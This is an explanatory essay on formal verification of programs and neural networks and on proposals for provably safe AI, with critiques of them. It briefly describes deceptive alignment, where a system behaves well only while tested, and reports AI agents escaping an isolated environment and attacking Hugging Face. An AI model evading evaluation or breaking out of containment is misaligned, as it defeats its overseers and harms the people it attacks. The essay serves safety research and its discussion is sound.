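# Formal verification of programs derived from neural networks: can powerful AI systems carry high-assurance guarantees?

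## What a formal guarantee is, and what it can be about

Formal verification means proving, with mathematics that a machine can check, that a program meets a stated specification for every input its assumptions allow. In 1949 Alan Turing proved by hand that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right number. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that program proofs still follow Turing's pattern of breaking the program into single instructions, proving a small fact about each, and combining the facts. By 2009 an Australian group had done this for seL4, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the effort at 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code.

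Neural networks, the trained programs behind today's AI, raise the question of proof again because they both write software and are software themselves. How much a proof can guarantee in either case depends on what a formal proof does and does not establish. A very small program is enough to show this.

### Testing and proof

The function below clamps a number to a range. A programmer might use it to keep a motor's speed within limits.

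```
def clamp(x, lo, hi):
    if x < lo: return lo
    if x > hi: return hi
    return x
```

A tester tries three inputs with the range 0 to 10. The input 5 gives 5, −3 gives 0 and 12 gives 10. All three outputs are correct, and together the tests run every line. But a program can pass tests that run every line and still fail on other inputs. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the example of a one-line program that sets z to x/y if x < y and to y/x otherwise. The pairs (4, 2) and (8, 16) exercise both branches without error, but (0, −1) and (−1, 0) both make the program divide by zero.

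Testing every possible input would amount to a proof, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out for functions with finitely many inputs. This is rarely practical. Clamp takes three numbers, and if each is a 32-bit integer, there are 2⁹⁶ combinations. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about two and a half trillion years.

A proof gets through them all by reasoning about kinds of input. It needs a specification first, meaning a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. For clamp, with whole numbers and lo ≤ hi, the result r should meet two conditions:

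- r lies in the range: lo ≤ r ≤ hi.
- No number in the range is closer to x: for every m with lo ≤ m ≤ hi, |r − x| ≤ |m − x|.

Neither condition mentions how to compute r. The proof then takes the three return statements in turn.

If x < lo, the function returns lo. This is in the range because lo ≤ hi, and every other number in the range is further above x. If x > hi, the function returns hi, which is in the range for the same reason, and every other number in the range is further below x. Otherwise, lo ≤ x ≤ hi, and the function returns x itself, at distance zero. Any three whole numbers with lo ≤ hi fall under one of these cases, so the specification holds for all of them, including those a tester would not think to try.

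### What the proof takes for granted

The argument depends on lo ≤ hi. If the lower limit exceeds the upper one, there is no right answer. The C++ reference site cppreference lists the behaviour of the language's standard clamp function as undefined in that case.

The last case also implicitly assumed that a number neither below lo nor above hi must lie between them. That is true of whole numbers, but not always of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. Floating-point numbers include a special value called NaN ("not a number"), and every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false. If the code above receives NaN, both comparisons are false, so it returns NaN, which is not between lo and hi. The documentation of one clamp function for the language Rust, on Docs.rs, warns of this result. The theorem is still true, but it covers only whole numbers.

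Every formal guarantee therefore has a conditional form: **under assumptions A, program P satisfies specification S**. This form goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, which introduced a notation with the precondition first, then the program in braces, then the promised result. Hoare's version guarantees the result only if the program finishes, which Clamp always does because it has no loops.

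A machine can check that a proof leads from the assumptions A and the program P to the specification S, but that check does not establish that the checking software is sound, that S captures what people meant, or that A is true of the machine and the world in which P will run. These three premises come from outside the proof, and any of them can be false even when the proof is valid.

Binary search, the standard method for finding an entry in a sorted list, is a well-known case in which the assumptions failed. The computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a version correct in a textbook. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that Bentley's program and the one Bloch wrote for Java's library contained the same bug. Both find the middle of the list by computing (low + high) / 2, which is correct for mathematical integers. But machine integers have a largest value, and in a list of around a billion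 entries the sum can exceed it and become negative. The bug was in Java's library for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Hoare's 1969 paper had already listed three things a computer might do on overflow (stop, stick at the maximum, or wrap around) and warned that a proof relying on one of them holds only on machines that behave that way.

Even when a proof is correct, the specification can be too weak to rule out a useless program. If the specification for clamp had only the first condition, that r lies in the range, a program that ignores x and always returns lo would satisfy it. Theorems about real software can have the same weakness. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) describes an experiment in which Kim Morrison, a research software engineer, had Anthropic's AI model Claude rewrite the compression library zlib. Claude also proved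 that for every input under about a gigabyte, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing returns the original data. This property is strong and useful, but a pair of functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, because the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to follow the zlib format. The project relied on the existing library's own tests to check that the new version agreed with it.

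A contradictory set of assumptions is worse still. If a theorem assumes both lo ≤ hi and hi < lo, no input meets the condition, so any conclusion follows. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification in cryptography, warns that a vacuous or misstated theorem of this sort passes the checker "while establishing nothing". No tool can determine by itself whether a specification is the intended one. Lahiri (2026) says in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on that.

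### How a machine checks a proof

Computer scientists have more control over the soundness of the checker than over the other premises, because they can design for it. People, and now AI systems, write proofs in software called a proof assistant, which checks them mechanically. The main proof assistants are Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Writing out every logical step by hand would be too laborious, so users rely on tactics, which are programs that search for steps and fill them in. Tactics can be complicated and have bugs. In Lean, every tactic must therefore output a full proof in a simple core language, which is checked by the kernel, a separate component that only checks proofs. If a bug makes a tactic output an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it.

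So only the kernel has to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. De Moura puts its size at a few thousand lines of code. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI system wrote it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that relied on this to delegate most of its proof work to AI agents without having to trust their output.

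Tools such as Dafny and Verus automate more of the work, an approach that *VeriBase* (2026) contrasts with interactive proof. The programmer writes the code and its specification together. The tool turns both into one logical formula and passes it to an automated solver, typically Z3. The solver then tries to satisfy the formula's negation, as *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) explains. For clamp, this means looking for values of x, lo and hi that meet the assumptions but break the specification. If the solver proves that none exist, the program passes. This saves a great deal of labour on routine code. However, according to *AlgoVeri* (2026), the user has to trust a much larger body of software than Lean's kernel, and some problems are still too hard for the solver.

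The trusted base is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. It includes the checker and the theorem statement, and usually much more. The cryptography project just mentioned also trusts the Rust compiler, the processor, and the programmers who call its code to respect the stated preconditions. Its proofs show that the code computes the right answers, but don't establish whether an attacker could learn secrets by timing it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists, among other things, some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. Klein and colleagues say that their verification is "not an absolute guarantee", but that it rules out 7,500 lines of C as a source of flaws, so anyone looking for a flaw has to look in the assumptions or the specification.

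A verifier is complete if it can confirm every true claim of the kind it handles. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses a slightly stronger definition for neural networks, under which a complete verifier must produce either a proof or a counterexample in finite time. A verifier can be sound without being complete, or complete in the first sense without being sound. A tool that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless, while a tool that approved every claim would be complete in the first sense but would give wrong answers about the false claims.

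### A neural network as a program

A neural network is a program made of layers of arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and another fixed number, and usually applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. Albarghouthi's smallest example has a single input x and computes max(0, 2x + 1). If x is between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 is between 1 and 3, and so is the output. This statement, including its assumption about x, is a formal guarantee about the network.

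Two such units can do the job of clamp for the range 0 to 1:

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Below 0 both terms are zero, between 0 and 1 only the first is nonzero, and above 1 the difference is always 1. A person chose the numbers in this example. In a real network, people write the layout of the layers and a training procedure, which sets the numbers by adjusting them little by little to reduce the error on a large set of examples. Nobody writes the numbers that determine the network's behaviour.

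Suppose training on inputs between −1 and 2 turned the first term into 1.003 × max(0, x). On those inputs the network would be off by at most 0.006, and a tester would probably accept it. At x = 1,000 it would return 4 instead of 1. An attempt to prove that the output never exceeds 1 would fail and expose the fault, but a proof that the output is within 0.01 of the right answer for inputs between −1 and 2 would succeed. Large language models use more kinds of operation and billions of learned numbers, but they are programs in the same sense. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) states the verification problem in the form used above for clamp: for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds, where f is the network, P the assumption and Q the specification.

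The first difficulty is specifying Q. No one can define mathematically what counts as recognising a cat or correctly translating English into Hindi, and Albarghouthi observes that this is why people train networks for such tasks. People can often specify a narrower property, such as that changing a few pixels should not change the label on a photograph, or that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left.

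### Which program carries the guarantee

When people ask whether powerful AI could carry a formal guarantee, they may have any of three programs in mind.

One possible subject of a guarantee is the trained network itself, which answers questions or steers an aircraft. It exists and its arithmetic is fully known, but its weights have no structure designed to make proofs easier, and most of what it does has no complete specification.

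Another is a program extracted from the network, ordinary code that reproduces something the network learned and runs in its place. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect powerful verified programs to be either extracted this way or written directly by an AI system, because they find the inner workings of language models "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compares extraction to a person putting part of what they know into Python, and conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they know. If the extracted code is readable, it may be no harder to verify than other software. However, it is unclear how much of a powerful network's ability can be extracted in that form, and a proof about the extracted program does not apply to the original network.

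The remaining candidate is a program that the network wrote. In what Tegmark calls vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification and an AI system produces both the code and a machine-checked proof that the code meets it. The system can choose code that is easy to reason about, and can discard failed attempts until the checker accepts one. Nobody has to understand or trust the network, but the guarantee covers only the program. For example, a verified clamp function is no evidence about what the system that wrote it will do with access to a bank account.

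Some of the disagreement in this field is between people talking about different programs. Someone could, without contradiction, expect proofs about AI-written code to become routine and proofs about large networks never to arrive. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that people can build powerful AI that provably meets human requirements, and that nothing else will keep it under control. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) holds that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. Others would prove properties of the software around AI, which is close to de Moura's plan to rebuild cryptography, compilers, storage and other critical software with proofs built in.

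## The case that powerful AI can be proved safe

The most ambitious position in this field starts from Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that an AI system, however capable, cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. For example, the sum of two even numbers is always even, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), so a superintelligence could not find two even numbers with an odd sum. It might persuade a panel of experts to accept a false safety claim, but a sound proof checker would reject any supposed proof of that claim.

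Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, who founded the organisation Beneficial AI Research, want designs that would withstand a hostile superintelligence. They think training networks to follow human preferences is valuable but not enough, partly because anyone can retrain a freely available model to do harm. They argue that an AI system's computations endanger people only when they lead to actions in the world, so people need to control which programs powerful hardware runs and which actions machines carry out. If running a program or carrying out an action requires a checked proof, it no longer matters at those points whether the AI system that supplied the proof is honest.

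### Proof-carrying code

The mechanism comes from 1990s operating-systems research. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) asked how an operating system could safely run somebody else's code inside its core. Their main case was packet filters, small programs that pick out which incoming network messages an application receives. A filter runs fastest inside the core, but a faulty one can corrupt everything else there. One remedy was to check each memory access as the filter ran, which slowed it down. Another was to accept only code with a trusted author's cryptographic signature, but a signature doesn't show that the code is safe.

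With proof-carrying code, the receiver (the "code consumer") first publishes a safety policy. The author (the "code producer") proves that the program obeys the policy and ships the proof with the program. The consumer checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times at full speed.

One of Necula and Lee's examples shows why the consumer need not trust the producer. An operating system keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. A visiting program receives the address r of its own entry. The policy lets it read both words, but lets it write the data word only if the tag is not zero. Suppose a producer submits this program:

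```
tag = memory[r]
if tag == 0: return
memory[r + 8] = new_value
```

A simple procedure derives a verification condition from the code. If this logical statement is true, no step breaks the policy. Here the condition is that r is readable and that, if the tag at r is not zero, r + 8 is writable. Both parts follow from the policy, so the producer can prove them. Without the second line of code, the condition would be that r + 8 is writable whatever the tag. This does not follow from the policy, so no valid proof exists and the operating system rejects the program.

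Necula explained the following year in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the consumer works out the condition afresh from the code it receives. A producer therefore gains nothing by attaching a proof about another program. If somebody alters the code on the way, the condition usually changes and the old proof fails. If the proof still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy. The consumer has to trust the policy and a short checking program, but not the producer or the producer's tools.

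Checking a proof for one of the packet filters took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made by the other methods Necula and Lee compared. These were easy cases, since the filters had no loops and the policy was mostly about memory access. Software found the proofs automatically, but Necula and Lee named automatic proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends largely on AI removing this obstacle.

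### From discovery to hardware

Their plan has three steps. First, AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge. Second, they turn these into proof-carrying code. Third, a global industry standard ensures that powerful hardware and its operating systems run only code with a valid proof that it meets specifications suited to the level of risk. People decide on the specifications, with help from AI, and write the proof checker themselves.

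Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, a view they admit is controversial. Networks are good at learning, they argue, because training can adjust their parameters in small steps that reduce the error, while a search through all possible Python programs has no such gradual path. After training, though, a network is only one of many ways to organise a large parallel computation, so they expect verified code that does the same job to run just as efficiently. In his 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gave the example of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio working out a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. People would ask Bengio for the code and verify it rather than put him on board to steer.

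This concession limits the claim to proofs about the software that people deploy. The plan does not need proofs about anything like today's large language models, but it does need a way to move what those models have learned into ordinary code. A network might write out its own knowledge, but Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this may work only for systems that have already reached human level, which some researchers think would be too late. Their alternative is to have another AI system study the network's trained weights.

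The last step needs machines that cannot skip the check. Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware as physical hardware that operates under a provable contract, a formal specification that secure hardware enforces before any action happens. In Omohundro's later essay, *Regulating AGI*, a participant submits a proposed action with a proof that it meets the contract's terms, and the action goes ahead if and only if the proof passes the check. Provable contracts are modeled on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out payments automatically. A smart contract has to spell out what to do in every situation, whereas a provable contract only states the conditions an action must meet and leaves the choice of action to the AI system.

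Under such a contract, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) could refuse to run any program that lacked a suitable proof. It could also stop working outside a permitted area, or when a regulator stopped issuing the digital tokens it needed to run. If someone tampered with the chip, sensors would trigger the deletion of its cryptographic keys. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply these contracts first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to GPUs and the factories and supply chains that produce them. Meta-contracts, as they call them, would set the rules for changing other contracts, for example by a vote.

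Omohundro proposes that people write the rules in advance instead of approving each action, because he thinks people are too slow to follow a complex AI system and can be bribed, blackmailed or manipulated.

A provable contract does not require the AI system behind it to be proof-carrying code. A neural network that nobody understands can propose actions, as long as it also supplies a proof that each one is acceptable. The plan therefore offers two guarantees, a broader one from proof-carrying code that applies to everything the program will do, and a narrower one from contracts that applies only to the actions submitted to them. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to answers, with a framework in which an AI system returns each one with a machine-checkable proof.

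### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a wider family of approaches that includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. The seventeen authors include both of them, along with Bengio, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and Dalrymple of ARIA, the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme. In their framework, a guarantee about an AI system comes from three parts:

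- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Proving that nobody will get hurt requires a world model, which describes how a program's outputs lead to outcomes. The specifications for clamp and for the table entry didn't need one because they covered only a program's inputs, outputs and memory.

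Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives a selection.

| Part | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model with a proof that it is faithful to the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
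| Specification (levels 0–7) | 1: human judges go by their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 4: an automated tool that searches for inputs that cause failures | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

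They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can run for a limited time and then report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. They consider level 10 unnecessary for formal proofs because a short program can check them. One system can also mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

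The framework also relaxes what counts as a guarantee. Instead of showing that a violation is impossible, the verifier may show that

P(violation) ≤ ε for every probability distribution that the world model allows.

When ε is zero, the proof establishes complete safety relative to the model. The model may allow many probability distributions, because people sometimes know what could happen but not how likely it is. For example, nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, but the model can list what a person might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is acceptable in every case.

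The bound depends on the model's accuracy, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple correction for model error. If the model has a probability of at most δ of being wrong at each of n steps, a property proved from it holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a thousand, that minimum is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. A guarantee for a long-running system therefore needs an extremely accurate model. Alternatively, they suggest approving the system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

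Bounds of this kind already exist for AI agents. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for enforcing security policies that depend on fallible detectors, such as one that looks for personal data. Suppose a leak requires two detectors to fail, and each misses 1% of cases. If the misses are independent, both fail in 0.01% of cases, but if they always miss the same cases, both fail in 1%. The method computes an upper bound that holds whatever the correlation. On standard benchmarks for agents that use software tools, it gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods. It does not provide the detectors' own failure rates, which have to be obtained separately.

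### One action, step by step

Dalrymple and colleagues list self-driving cars among their examples. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 30 metres short of a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting, and the AI system proposes to hold that speed for one more second. The figures are only illustrative.

In the world model, a backup system brakes if the verifier has not approved a further action by the end of the second, and the car then slows by at least 5 metres per second every second. The pedestrian may step onto the crossing at any moment, and the model gives no probability for this. The specification is that the car must never move on the crossing while someone is on it.

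The verifier calculates how far the car could travel before it stops. The car covers 10 metres during the second and at most 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. It can therefore stop at least 10 metres short of the crossing, whatever the pedestrian does, and the verifier approves the action. At 15 metres per second, the car could travel up to 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 metres under the same proposal. A pedestrian who stepped out at the wrong moment would be a counterexample, so the verifier would reject the proposal and the backup system would brake at once, stopping the car within 22.5 metres.

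Now suppose the brakes fall short of the assumed strength at most once in ten million uses. The verifier can no longer certify that a violation is impossible, but it can certify an ε of 10⁻⁷ for this action. Over a million such actions, the bounds on the chance of a violation add up to 10%, so a fleet of cars would need a far smaller ε for each action.

The verifier never examined the network that made the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues think this approach may often be easier because a model of the world can be much simpler than a system that acts well in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well. They leave open how often this holds in other domains.

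A cautious model can restrict the car too much, however. As the car gets closer to the crossing, only lower and lower speeds pass the check. If the model assumes the pedestrian might step out at any instant, the verifier will never let the car drive over the crossing. Engineers have to add another assumption, perhaps that pedestrians stay put while their light is red, and the guarantee then depends on it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check the model's assumptions during use. If an assumption fails, a trustworthy backup system would bring the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller in traffic would be dangerous.

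### Why testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that testing can provide some numerical evidence of safety. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles. This is fairly weak evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of passing the test. Conditions also change; for example, human drivers might become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

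Testing provides even weaker evidence about a system that can tell when it is being tested. Researchers use the term deceptive alignment for a system that behaves well during evaluation in order to pass. If a program behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, even a million clean tests provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise. A proof about the program covers both cases because it covers every input. Requiring a proof for each proposed action helps in a different way, because the requirement applies whenever a deceptive system chooses to propose something harmful.

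Guaranteed safe AI still requires some testing. In the car example, engineers would have to test the brakes to find their failure rate. But the approach moves testing from the AI system to parts of the world that, like brakes, mostly behave the same whether or not they are being tested. This is less true of the parts of a model that describe people or other AI systems.

Tests can miss a route that a capable AI system finds, and an attacker needs only one. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes a breach in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. The agents combined previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out through the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RESI, a research institute whose founders include cryptographers,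 wants developers to specify safety properties in advance and build them in, instead of testing for problems afterwards.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many cases by using an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. For the car, the invariant is that it can still stop before the crossing. Each approved action preserves this, so the car remains safe relative to the model however many actions it takes.

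Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that a system with no safety proof must have a flaw. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may find. For a finite machine this is right in principle, because a search through every reachable state will either find a violation or amount to a proof. But a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and Kang and Kim point out that nobody could check them all. A system can therefore be safe even though no one can find, or even write down, a proof. The argument is still a good reason to design systems so that a manageable proof exists, as Kang and Kim also recommend.

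In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without figures on their side effects.

### What has to be true

Every formal guarantee depends on three premises, which concern the checker, the specification and the assumptions. Kang and Kim add a fourth, that the logic itself is consistent. The case for provably safe AI depends on all four holding against an opponent that may be more intelligent than the people who set them up.

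The plan also needs AI systems that can find the proofs at an affordable cost, for properties far more complex than the memory rules that Necula and Lee proved for packet filters. Where the plan replaces neural networks with ordinary code, that code has to reproduce most of what made the networks useful.

The hardest premise to accept may be that an adequate world model can be built. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI system can only be dangerous if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such plans are possible, so are sufficiently accurate models. But this last argument shows only that a good enough model could exist somewhere in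 the system's weights, not that anyone could write it in a form that people can audit and a verifier can use.

Finally, every dangerous action has to pass through a check. A sandbox or contract can block only the actions that pass through it, and the agents in July found a path around the check. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore require all providers of sufficiently powerful hardware to enforce the standard. This requirement depends on governments and manufacturers around the world as much as on mathematics.

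More modest goals need fewer of these premises. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that the requirement that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials is quite easy to specify formally. Proving it would not require a definition of harm or a model of society. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with problems of this kind.

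## The case that such guarantees are out of reach

Most critics of provably safe AI doubt that anyone can prove much about viruses, drones or people. They accept the mathematics and agree that no AI system can prove a falsehood, and some of them build verification tools themselves.

In early 2025, Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to a range of critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The two critiques Ammann considered most substantive were Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Omohundro has also answered both.

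### Proofs about symbols

Dickson mainly criticises a passage in which Tegmark and Omohundro imagine terrorists using AI to design and spread a deadly virus. The two write that provably safe infrastructure would make the attack fail at every stage, because DNA synthesis machines, drones and data centres would not operate without a proof of safety.

Dickson objects that proofs apply only to systems of symbols with complete rules. A programming language can have complete rules, but Dickson holds that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like them. A proof about a drone therefore covers, at best, a rough approximation of the drone over a short period.

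Dickson uses the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of what formal verification does well. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool that explores every state a design can reach to rule out internal design errors in the landing system's computer. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, so on these figures perfect software would cut the chance of failure only from about 50% to 40%.

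*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of the same gap inside a computer. Suppose somebody proves from the circuit diagram that a program can't change memory cell 2. In a "rowhammer" attack, the program can still change it by rapidly rewriting cells 1 and 3 on either side, which creates an electromagnetic disturbance. Although the book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, the supplement doesn't ask for a proof of safety, which it describes as "probably not possible even in principle".

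In his response to Dickson, Omohundro draws the opposite lesson from rowhammer. He points out that engineers work with a stack of models, each resting on a more detailed one below, and that rowhammer attacks a layer beneath the digital one. He would model that layer too and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous pattern of memory accesses.

He also disputed the premise about physics, citing the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known theory covers everything in ordinary experience, though not extremes such as black holes and the early universe. If Carroll is right, known physics includes all the fundamental rules that AI safety needs. Others in the discussion replied that even when the rules are known, nobody can calculate everyday events from quantum field theory, and that engineers use separate approximations for each job, often fitted to measurements.

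Omohundro's answer was that a proof doesn't need a simulation, and his example was a mass on a spring. If the mass is m, the spring's stiffness is k and the distance from the resting point is x, the acceleration a obeys ma = −kx. With v for the speed, the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy, E = ½mv² + ½kx², is constant because its rate of change, mva + kxv = v(ma + kx), is zero. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, so the mass never gets further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long it swings. An upper limit on the energy is therefore enough to limit how far the mass can travel from that point, even if its starting position is unknown.

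The spring example is a good reply to the claim that proofs about physical systems always need detailed simulation and exact measurements. But it works because the spring has a simple conserved quantity and no outside force acts on it. Nobody has found anything comparable that would bound what a virus does in a human body. A few examples from engineering don't settle the factual question of whether useful bounds of this kind exist for the systems people worry about most.

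### The virus and the list of approved sequences

Dickson's case is strongest in biology. He argues that certifying a DNA sequence as harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one cell of two billion atoms, and they chose an artificially minimal cell to make this manageable.

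A perfect simulator would also need data about the body it was simulating. In 2024, Google scientists finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. The sample contained 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. The Google map also still contained errors that people had to correct by hand. Dickson adds that Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem of initial conditions only in a footnote.

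Guarantees against misinformation may be even harder. A developer can't know whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, and so can't know whose minds to model. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

Hatfield-Dodds was equally blunt about DNA, saying that the proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed this. In his account, a biosafety board decides which sequences are acceptable and signs them cryptographically, and the synthesis machine rejects any sequence without a valid signature. The proof would have to show that the machine does this even when someone tries to tamper with it, which would not involve any biology.

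This narrow claim avoids the objection from biology, but the advocates had claimed more. Tegmark and Omohundro's virus scenario includes a biochemical design AI that produces only designs "provably safe for humans". Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which a verifier keeps the risk of harmful uses of a sequence below a set bound. A signature establishes that a board approved the sequence, but the board can be wrong. Requiring a signature also blocks new sequences until somebody has reviewed them. Hatfield-Dodds challenged advocates to write a specification for a biology laboratory that would prevent unsafe outcomes without stopping the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research.

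One defender of such guarantees pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a bound on the probability of harm, which need not be zero. Dickson answered that a weak bound is of little use against people trying to cause harm. If a machine makes a dangerous sequence in 1% of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. He also suspected that proving even a weak bound would take nearly as detailed a model as proving a strong one. That seems right for predicting the effects of a new virus, but not for simple equipment such as brakes, whose failure rate engineers can measure.

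Dickson's last limitation is that a buyer can't tell from a valid proof about a synthesis machine whether the machine they receive matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or hidden backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the system at all. Dickson expects that guarantees about deployed systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and which would create new security risks. Omohundro would rely on tamper-sensing hardware and trustworthy records of each part's manufacture and maintenance. These would reduce the need for inspections, but someone would still have to trust the factory and the sensors.

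### What engineering practice shows

Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money even if AI had never existed. If such proofs were remotely practical, he says, several examples should come to mind, and none do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book mentioned above, made a related argument in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, using the example of NASA's Mars Observer probe. The probe cost $813 million and its engineers knew all the relevant physics, but they lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Yudkowsky says aerospace engineers know better than to suggest a mathematical guarantee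 for a space probe. His explanation is mainly about statistical guarantees, which fail when conditions in use differ from conditions in testing. A worst-case proof avoids that problem, but it would cover this failure only if the model included the leaking valve.

Omohundro offered bridges as a counterexample. There are about five million in the world, and they rarely fall, because engineers follow precise rules based on equations and tables of material properties. AI could translate these rules into a formal language, and a proof checker could then confirm that a design obeys them. One reader objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably find a design that obeyed every rule and still failed. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and said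 this was why engineers need proofs that a design is safe against a stated class of attackers.

In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Another reader asked how anyone could prove that a ship would not lose power at the wrong moment. Omohundro replied that in general people can't prevent physical failures, but can put accurate bounds on their probability and limit the damage. Dickson could accept most of this reply.

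Some proofs about physical systems do exist. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of part of ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions for avoiding collisions and that American regulators have since adopted. Their proof assumes that the aircraft respond correctly to those instructions. Whether this counts against Dickson depends on how much the proof is taken to show. He allows for conditional guarantees about simplified models, and this one falls well short of a guarantee that aircraft will never collide.

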